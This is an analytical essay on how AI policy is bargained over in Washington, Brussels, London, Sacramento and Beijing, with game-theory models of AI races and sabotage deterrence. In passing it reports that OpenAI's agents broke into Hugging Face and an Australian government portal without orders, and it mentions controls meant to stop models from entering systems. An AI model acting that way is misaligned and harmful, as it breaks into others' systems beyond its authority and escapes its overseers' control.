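On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence at a closed-door meeting with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities"; "SI" is the administration's new name for AI. According to MeriTalk, Johnson said the accord's commitments were voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding".

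Putnam's theory helps explain why the accord's commitments are so limited. Meta, Nvidia and Musk had opposed an industry-funded regulator the month before, and Trump had said he would not "hinder or stifle" the industry. An agreement that all of them would sign could hardly go beyond internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by company boards. Trump could present the accord to people worried about AI, and the companies could point to it in response to calls for a law.

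On 3 December, the administration's task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's list:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, each company is to announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".
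- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls respond directly to the summer's break-ins. The timetable makes it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the first board reviews will take place only about a month after the hiring deadline, so they can check that the controls exist but will have little evidence of whether the controls work. The companies choose their own auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The board committees will also vary in independence. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can elect Meta's directors, including those who would sit on its committee.

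A company that signed could still face legal trouble if it misled the public about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission can bring cases over deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a public promise. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. An administration that wants to keep the companies' cooperation might be slow to use this power.

### What became of the 2023 commitments?

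Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments were broader than the accord and included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and developing ways to label AI-generated content. The commitments had no deadlines, and the companies intended them to last until laws covered the same issues.

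President Biden's order made some of this a legal duty until Trump revoked it, but the companies' voluntary promises remained. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was only a little over half the available points, although OpenAI got 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The low scores show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. They do not prove that it broke the promise, because it may have good security that it does not describe in public.

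The accord's fixed dates and auditors make it easier for outsiders to check than the earlier commitments were, provided that the companies publish what the auditors find. But the earlier commitments gave outsiders more to check about the models themselves, such as whether a company had reported a new model's abilities and limitations.

### Rivals on the same side of the table

Officials often have to bargain with several companies that want different things. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon contract terms that Anthropic had refused, which made it easier for Hegseth to do without Anthropic. Yet OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and technology trade associations also filed in its support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The associations had reason to worry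 that the Pentagon could treat their members the same way. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but Amazon's report still led to the suspension of Anthropic's best models.

The companies also disagreed about the length of the review in Trump's May order and about the regulator that Demis Hassabis proposed in the summer. OpenAI took its own position on the June order, which Altman said "gets the balance right". But the company also published a plan to have CAISI, the civilian testing centre, evaluate frontier models in place of the NSA (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Its executive Chris Lehane also worried that companies would not know when a model had reached the threshold for review. By praising the order, OpenAI could try to change how agencies carried it out without embarrassing the president.

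Putnam noted that negotiators sometimes try to influence the other side's constituents. AI executives go further when they call Trump, because he can overrule the officials they are negotiating with. In September Nvidia's Jensen Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a podcast event and put him on speaker. A company has little reason to make concessions to officials if a rival can undo the agreement by calling Trump.

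### Safety and self-interest

Vice President JD Vance said in September that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. The economist George Stigler raised a similar worry in 1971, when he argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $10 billion, but a third of the revenue of a start-up that earns $30 million.

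The labs say they want rules because their models could cause severe harm and because a lab that is careful alone loses ground to competitors. There is some evidence that they are sincere. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two limits on military use, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups. Two days before Lutnick's letter, it also asked that the government be given the power to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". The government then blocked Anthropic's own releases, and the company objected. Lutnick's letter did not follow the kind of process Anthropic had requested, which weakens any charge of hypocrisy.

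A company can also want a rule for both moral and commercial reasons. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. It is therefore more useful to examine a rule's effects than to guess at its supporters' motives. A rule that covers only models above a high capability threshold puts little burden on start-ups, while requiring every developer to have a licence would protect the companies that already have lawyers and testing teams.

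Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing one another, and regulation might force Meta to delay its models. A financial interest on one side therefore does not settle the argument.

### Donations and officials' investments

The Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times says technology companies have donated heavily to Trump and his affiliated organisations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million. Huang has given money towards the new White House ballroom, and Meta and other companies have made similar pledges. Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump.

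Some people who shape policy also have interests in the companies it affects, as Sacks does through his investment firm. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel that will recommend future military technologies. Its leaders, who work under Michael, include Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the panel breaks federal rules on open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon on 23 November to preserve the panel's records. She has not yet ruled on whether the panel broke the law. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says companies that send it ideas will get no advantage in winning contracts.

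None of this shows that a donation or an investment caused a particular decision. The Brockmans' gift did not stop the government from asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, or persuade the government to give CAISI the NSA's role. Huang and Zuckerberg did get what they wanted on the regulator, but they were asking a president who already disliked regulation to do nothing. Money may matter more by giving executives access to officials. To test that, an investigator could compare the dates of gifts with those of meetings and calls, and check whether companies that gave nothing got the same access.

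## How do the European Union, Britain, China and California decide?

In Washington, an executive can persuade the president to stop a policy that officials have spent months negotiating. No single official in Brussels has that much power, but the governor of California comes close. The table shows who has to agree in each place, where most of the bargaining happens, and a recent example.

| Government | Who must agree | Where most bargaining happens | Recent decision |
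|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Parliament and a large majority of member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Private three-way negotiations | Delay of the rules for high-risk AI (July 2026) |
| Britain | The cabinet, then Parliament | Between departments and the prime minister's office | Leaving a frontier AI bill out of the government's plans (September 2026) |
| California | Both houses of the legislature and the governor | Between a bill's author, companies and the governor's office | Signing SB 53 (2025) and SB 813 (2026) |
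| China | For a regulation, the agencies that sign it; for a law, also the State Council and the legislature | Among agencies, within limits that party leaders set | Promising a general AI law without presenting a draft (November 2026) |

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can both amend a proposal but must pass the same text. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote for it. Negotiators from the three bodies usually settle the text beforehand in private meetings called trilogues. The Commission has no vote at this stage, but it often drafts the compromises.

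The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on the companies that build such models. By October, the negotiators were moving towards a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Then France and Germany objected, and the Parliament's team walked out of a meeting on 10 November. Later that month, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

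The three governments argued that Europe should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. France and Germany also had start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were building general-purpose models and lobbied against the rules. The three governments needed only one ally to block the law, because four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council, and these three had about 47%.

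But all sides stood to lose if the talks collapsed. Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted a deal before its term ended in December, and the Parliament faced elections the following June. The negotiators agreed on 8 December after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" would also have to test them, protect them from theft, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

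The three governments got their codes, but companies would use them to show that they were obeying binding rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This is close to the compromise taking shape in October, so the paper seems to have changed less than the alarm at the time suggested. Member states also won wider exceptions for police use of facial recognition in the same talks. Those exceptions could have been part of a trade, but trilogues have no public minutes that would show it.

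The bargaining then moved to the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Campaign groups complained that the model developers got separate workshops with the experts. The third draft made it optional for companies to assess several risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final version, published in July 2025, two months late, requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties but gave up an easy way to prove that it meets them.

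That summer, more than 40 European executives asked the EU to postpone the Act for two years. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these rules would have applied. They now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. The Parliament and Council took eight months to postpone part of the Act, compared with three years to pass it. The deadline sped up agreement, because without a deal companies would have had to follow the rules before the standards were ready. The same package banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which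 gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for it.

### Britain

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, so the hardest step for a bill is often getting into the government's programme. The responsible minister needs other departments to agree, and a cabinet committee decides which bills get time in Parliament. The prime minister's office, Number 10, can speed a bill up or hold it back.

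In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the UK AI Safety Institute that November. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that he found one frontier AI researcher in the department when he arrived. He had the prime minister's support and recruited people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities. In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give the government early access to their models. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given access to a model before releasing it. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

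The labs probably gave UK AISI access because it was useful to them and could not stop a release. Its staff find weaknesses that a company wants to fix, and they can draw on the British intelligence services' knowledge. But a lab that can refuse access can also limit it, as UK AISI found when it ran out of time with Astra.

A law could have made access compulsory. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the labs' voluntary promises binding and give the institute more independence.

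By then Number 10 was more interested in growth. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted the investor Matt Clifford's plan to expand the AI industry and said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The Guardian reported in February that ministers had put the bill off, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Musicians, writers and their allies in the House of Lords had been fighting the government over the use of their work to train models. Adding copyright turned a short bill about a few labs into a long one that affected every creative industry, which gave many more people a reason to oppose it. Kyle moved to another department that September.

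The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single regulator. The committee can embarrass ministers, and they normally have to reply to it, but it cannot add a bill to the government's legislative programme.

The public record shows each postponement better than the reasons for it. Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, and the claim about Trump rests on unnamed sources. The choices could all have come from a government that agreed on putting growth and American goodwill first, or from departments that wanted different bills and never agreed on one. Other departments' comments on Kyle's draft would help to tell these explanations apart.

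### California

In California, a bill's supporters have to satisfy the governor. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but as of 2024 they had last done so in 1979.

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature in August 2024. Before the final votes, Wiener dropped plans for a new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, partly to meet Anthropic's objections. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that its rules singled out the largest models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and did not depend on how people used the models. He also asked a group of academics to advise on a better approach.

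Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
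| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation |

Wiener made most of the concessions. SB 53 still singles out the largest models, which Newsom had criticised in 2024, so the bill's lighter duties probably mattered more to Newsom than its scope. The academics' report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and gave him a public reason to sign. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The companies also gave up less than they would have under SB 1047, since most of them already published safety frameworks, although frameworks they could once ignore now have legal force in California.

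SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, returned to the outside checks that SB 53 had left out. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would get some protection if an injured person sued. Such a trade can win over companies that would fight a compulsory audit, but it mainly disadvantages people whom AI might injure in future, who have no part in the bargaining.

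Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If the governor's consent matters as much as these bills suggest, his successor could change which laws California passes even if the legislature and the companies stay the same.

### Who writes China's AI rules?

Many people help shape China's AI rules, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), though foreigners often assume that President Xi Jinping makes every important decision. Sheehan started with three published sets of rules and looked for the people who had first suggested their contents. He describes the process as a funnel with four layers. It starts with an event, such as the launch of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and the Communist Party's ideology determine whether the event counts as a problem. Academics, journalists and companies then debate what to do, and party and state agencies turn some of their ideas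 into rules. Proposals often go back and forth between the layers.

China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with a Communist Party campaign against ByteDance in 2017. The company's apps chose news for each user automatically, which weakened the party's control over what people read. While officials were working on the problem, academics and journalists drew attention to delivery workers whose apps set them dangerous schedules, and the final rules included protections for those workers. Tencent influenced the next set of rules, on deepfakes, by popularising the milder term "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted. Officials had begun with temporary measures for particular applications and asked policy analysts to study the options, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

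The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, led all this work. It got its concerns onto the agenda of the party's Central Committee, drafted the rules, borrowed experts from institutes linked to other ministries, and brought in those ministries to sign the final text. Its officials had so much to learn that, when they first met companies about their algorithms, the companies had to use metaphors to explain the algorithms to them.

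Sheehan found no sign that Xi had intervened personally in these rules, as he had in other matters such as the crackdown on private tutoring. State media did not credit him with directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions. This evidence is indirect and stops in 2023. Xi has since taken more interest in AI, and in 2025 he warned the party's leaders that it could bring unprecedented risks.

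### Fragmented authoritarianism

Brødsgaard credits the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's 1988 study of Chinese policymaking. The term describes a system in which authority is divided below the very top. Many Chinese agencies have the same rank, so none can give the others orders, and a project that needs several of them can go ahead only if they agree. Lieberthal and Lampton explain in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992) that this leads to long negotiations between agencies that can in effect veto one another. They acknowledge that the model draws on Allison's work.

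In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI under its own name. The draft required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is practically impossible for a model trained on millions of web pages. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that academics held meetings and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

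The final version came out in July. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* reports that companies only had to take sufficient measures to improve their data, and that the rules no longer covered research or products that the public could not use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that seven agencies issued the final text and that the CAC had a smaller role. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, signed second. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* points out that the NDRC and the science ministry were listed above the industry and public security ministries. This order matters to Chinese officials because it affects their agencies' budgets and their own careers.

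This sequence fits fragmented authoritarianism. A content regulator wrote a strict draft, agencies responsible for growth joined in, and the text became looser. The main alternative explanation, that China's leaders acted together to help a struggling industry, fits the timing less well. The economy was weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023, and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. But the export controls and ChatGPT both came before the strict April draft, so a single actor responding to them should have written a softer draft in the first place. Between April and July, the group of agencies involved changed more than these pressures did.

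The leaders could still have used a strict draft to find out what companies could manage, and the academics may have persuaded the CAC that its demands were impossible. The NDRC's comments to the CAC would show whether there was a bargain, but neither agency has published them.

Companies do not always get what they want. In a post translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the data-compliance manager Chen He predicted that AI companies would collectively oppose China's draft rules on human-like chatbots. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents. The rules were harder to oppose on the grounds of growth because they dealt partly with risks to children.

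### The shelved AI law

In June 2023, China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, said it would begin preparing a general AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear by 2024. The State Council's annual plans for 2023 and 2024 listed the law, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "sound development" of AI. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan denied that this was a retreat and pointed out that other laws had dropped out of annual plans and passed later.

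Officials sounded more eager in 2026, but their promises were vague:

- In March, the legislature's Standing Committee planned "further research" on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. The justice minister promised to speed up that research, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported.
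- In May, the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive legislation. But the National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that AI was not among the 14 draft laws it intended to submit that year.
- In July, an NDRC spokesman said work on the law would speed up (TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*).
- On 3 November, another NDRC official said much the same. China still had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

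The May plan was closer to a return to China's 2023 position, although *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean* (Zhang, 2026) treated it as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law.

A lack of legislative time does not explain the delay. On 6 November, the legislature's Standing Committee adopted several laws, amended 15 others and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee removed the industry minister, whose ministry would have a large stake in any AI law.

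Fragmented authoritarianism is one possible explanation for the general law's slow progress. The law would settle which agency is in charge of what, so each agency could lose authority. By contrast, the CAC and six other agencies finished the generative AI rules in about three months. But the leadership may also have decided that a general law was unnecessary while narrower rules were working, or too risky while China was trying to catch up with the United States. Singer and Sheehan favour this kind of explanation. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak, and they link the law's postponement to the push for growth after ChatGPT. The slow progress fits both explanations. The NDRC's promises in July and November are stronger evidence of competition between agencies, because the CAC had led the earlier rules. If the published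 draft puts the NDRC in charge, that would also suggest that the agencies had been competing over the law.

Scholars also disagree about whether the model still describes China under Xi, who has created powerful party commissions to coordinate policy. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined a commission chaired by Xi that promotes cooperation between the army and civilian industry. Lim found that the agencies involved still seemed to want different things, but thought it too early to say whether the model had failed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* proposes "flexible authoritarianism" instead, in which leaders set the goals and let officials choose the means within unwritten limits. Both ideas allow for arguments between agencies, but they differ over whether the agencies can frustrate the leaders or are only using the freedom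 the leaders gave them.

The evidence is too thin to settle this. In the 1980s, researchers based the theory of fragmented authoritarianism mostly on interviews in China's economic agencies, one of six groups of agencies, and rarely met anyone above the rank of vice-minister. Today's accounts of AI policy depend heavily on published drafts, the order of signatures, academics' articles and conversations with people near the process. These sources show what changed and who was publicly involved, but reveal much less about the security services, the army or what Xi's closest advisers tell him.

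### Why US–China talks lack a counterpart

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that distrust is only one of the obstacles. In both governments, the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the ones with authority, and no single office combines testing skill, power over security matters and the right to negotiate.

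| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing skill | CAISSI; the NSA for cyberattacks; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Several institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Security authority | The NSA and other agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the army |
| Diplomacy | The State Department, with a large role for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The foreign ministry, with the commerce ministry on trade |

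CAISSI's closest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025. It is a network of institutes, not a government agency, and does no testing itself, though some members do. China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but cannot give orders to the CAC, the NDRC or the army. Officials who could bring these bodies together, such as Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, may never meet the Americans. On the American side, Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff, and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

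The American and Chinese governments have already held one set of talks, without result. In Geneva in May 2024, the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania. Singer and Sheehan say the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of diplomats with other priorities. The Asia Society thinks the talks did not survive the change of president mainly because both sides lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. But Trump's administration replaced many of the people and policies it inherited, so better-qualified delegates might not have saved the talks. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment that needed no model testing.

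If American and Chinese testers agreed on a score above which a model is too dangerous to release, neither CAISI nor the Chinese network could make labs in its own country comply. Diplomats could sign the agreement but would have trouble judging whether the test was any good. Checking a result would also require access to the model. Chinese researchers say they cannot assess safety without that access, but American officials may see a request for it as an attempt to obtain the technology.

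The Asia Society therefore expects several narrow channels, with experts comparing methods while security officials and diplomats supervise. Biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants a model to help other countries or terrorists. A Chinese government-backed safety framework from September 2025 already covers these dangers and loss of control. Cyberattacks are more urgent but harder to discuss, because each side would have to talk about abilities it may be using against the other.

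In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel requires less of them than a shared test would, but whoever receives a warning still has to understand it and quickly reach someone who can act. If a Chinese official had called about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, the American who answered would have had to identify the responsible lab before the lab knew.

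## When is it safe to model a lab or a government as a single actor?

Theorists who study AI races usually treat each lab or country as one player with one set of goals, so that they can work out how rivals should respond to one another. This leaves out the officials who make the decisions, but for some questions the omission matters very little.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

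score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

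Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

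"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where μ is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety, n is the number of teams, and e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival winning. If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. An extra team makes the race more dangerous because each team is then less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the harm its own carelessness would cause if it won. Enmity also raises the risk. With five teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 60% at e = 1 and 20% at e = 0.5.

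Knowledge makes matters worse. The table uses the paper's formulas, with μ = 2 and e = 1, to give the chance of disaster.

| What the teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

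Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then rarely one of the weak teams that take risks. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

Labs can compare one another's released models within days, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. This is a reason to worry about close races, but it doesn't justify secrecy about safety, because the teams in the model learn only about capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

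Adding committees to this model would make it harder to follow without changing its main lesson, that caution puts a team at a disadvantage in a close race. The values the theorist gives each outcome matter more. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players will race however large a shared catastrophe might be. In the simple case where a rival's launch would be just as dangerous as one's own, holding back does not make anyone safer.

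Other authors also treat countries as single players but give the outcomes different values. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The two countries end up sabotaging each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing does not serve a country's own interest, because it raises the danger and makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly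 all cognitive tasks.

Internal division matters to a race model when people in the same organisation value the same outcome differently. In November 2023, some of OpenAI's directors were willing to consider a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, which suggests that their e was low. Investors who stood to lose billions probably had a much higher e. With two teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capability, the chance of disaster is 50% if people with e = 1 control both labs, and zero if people with e = 0.5 do. A theorist who gives each lab a single e is therefore assuming which people control it.

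### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to national security. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threat of sabotage should deter each country from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The arrangement requires that each side's readiness to respond be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack, and that the most dangerous AI stay in the hands of "rational actors".

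Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 100 from an undisturbed project and lose 60 if a rival sabotaged it. If p is the probability of sabotage, the project's expected value is 100(1 − p) − 60p, or 100 − 160p, so the country should hold back if p is above 62.5%. A rival that was certain to respond would deter it. But the rival has to detect the project, interpret it correctly as a bid for dominance, and then decide to act. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, p is about 50% and the country should go ahead.

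Critics have concentrated on detection and interpretation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal suggests. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful countries would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They have a point, since the temptation remains even if deterrence is unreliable. But if it is unreliable, countries could end up sabotaging one another's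 projects without deterring anyone from pursuing them.

Divisions inside labs and governments make each step harder. A foreign intelligence service would be looking for things that a lab's own leaders may not know. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI's incident response leaders had not heard about the message board their staff had found in June.

The single-actor model could be more dangerous when officials use it to interpret another country's actions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered an Australian government portal without anyone ordering them to. If they had entered a Chinese lab's systems instead, officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Someone who assumes that the United States is a single actor will look for an American purpose behind an attack, even when there is none.

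The response also depends on people in several offices. The American testers who could recognise a dangerous project do not have the authority to respond to it, and a president who has that authority can change his mind after a phone call. This uncertainty could sometimes help deterrence, because a country cannot count on cautious officials in a rival government winning the argument. But it is a poor basis for policy, because hawkish officials could also respond to a false alarm.

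In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when countries may miscalculate. If she is right, policies that don't depend on reading a rival's intentions quickly and correctly have an advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one such policy, discouraging conflict by making the country's AI ecosystem more resilient. The protection of a data centre, for example, does not depend on which officials win a policy dispute in the White House.

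### A policy that needs two approvals

Suppose a lab's stated policy is to stop training if a certain test goes badly, but in practice two executives have to approve the stop. If each approves with probability 0.7, independently of the other, the lab stops in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the cases where the test goes badly. A rival who assumes the lab always follows its stated policy will expect about twice as many stops as actually occur.

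This mistake matters if the rival is deciding whether to stop too. Suppose that, compared with carrying on, the rival gains 40 if both labs stop and loses 60 if it stops alone. It should stop if it thinks the first lab has more than a 60% chance of stopping. If it takes the first lab's policy at face value, it expects to gain 40 by stopping. But the first lab has only a 49% chance of stopping, so the rival's actual expected result is a loss of 11 (0.49 × 40 − 0.51 × 60).

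Two executives at the same company rarely judge a case independently, because they read the same reports and answer to the same investors. If they always reach the same view, the lab stops in 70% of cases, and the rival can expect to gain 10 by stopping as well. In general, the probability of a stop is

P(stop) = 0.49 + 0.21ρ

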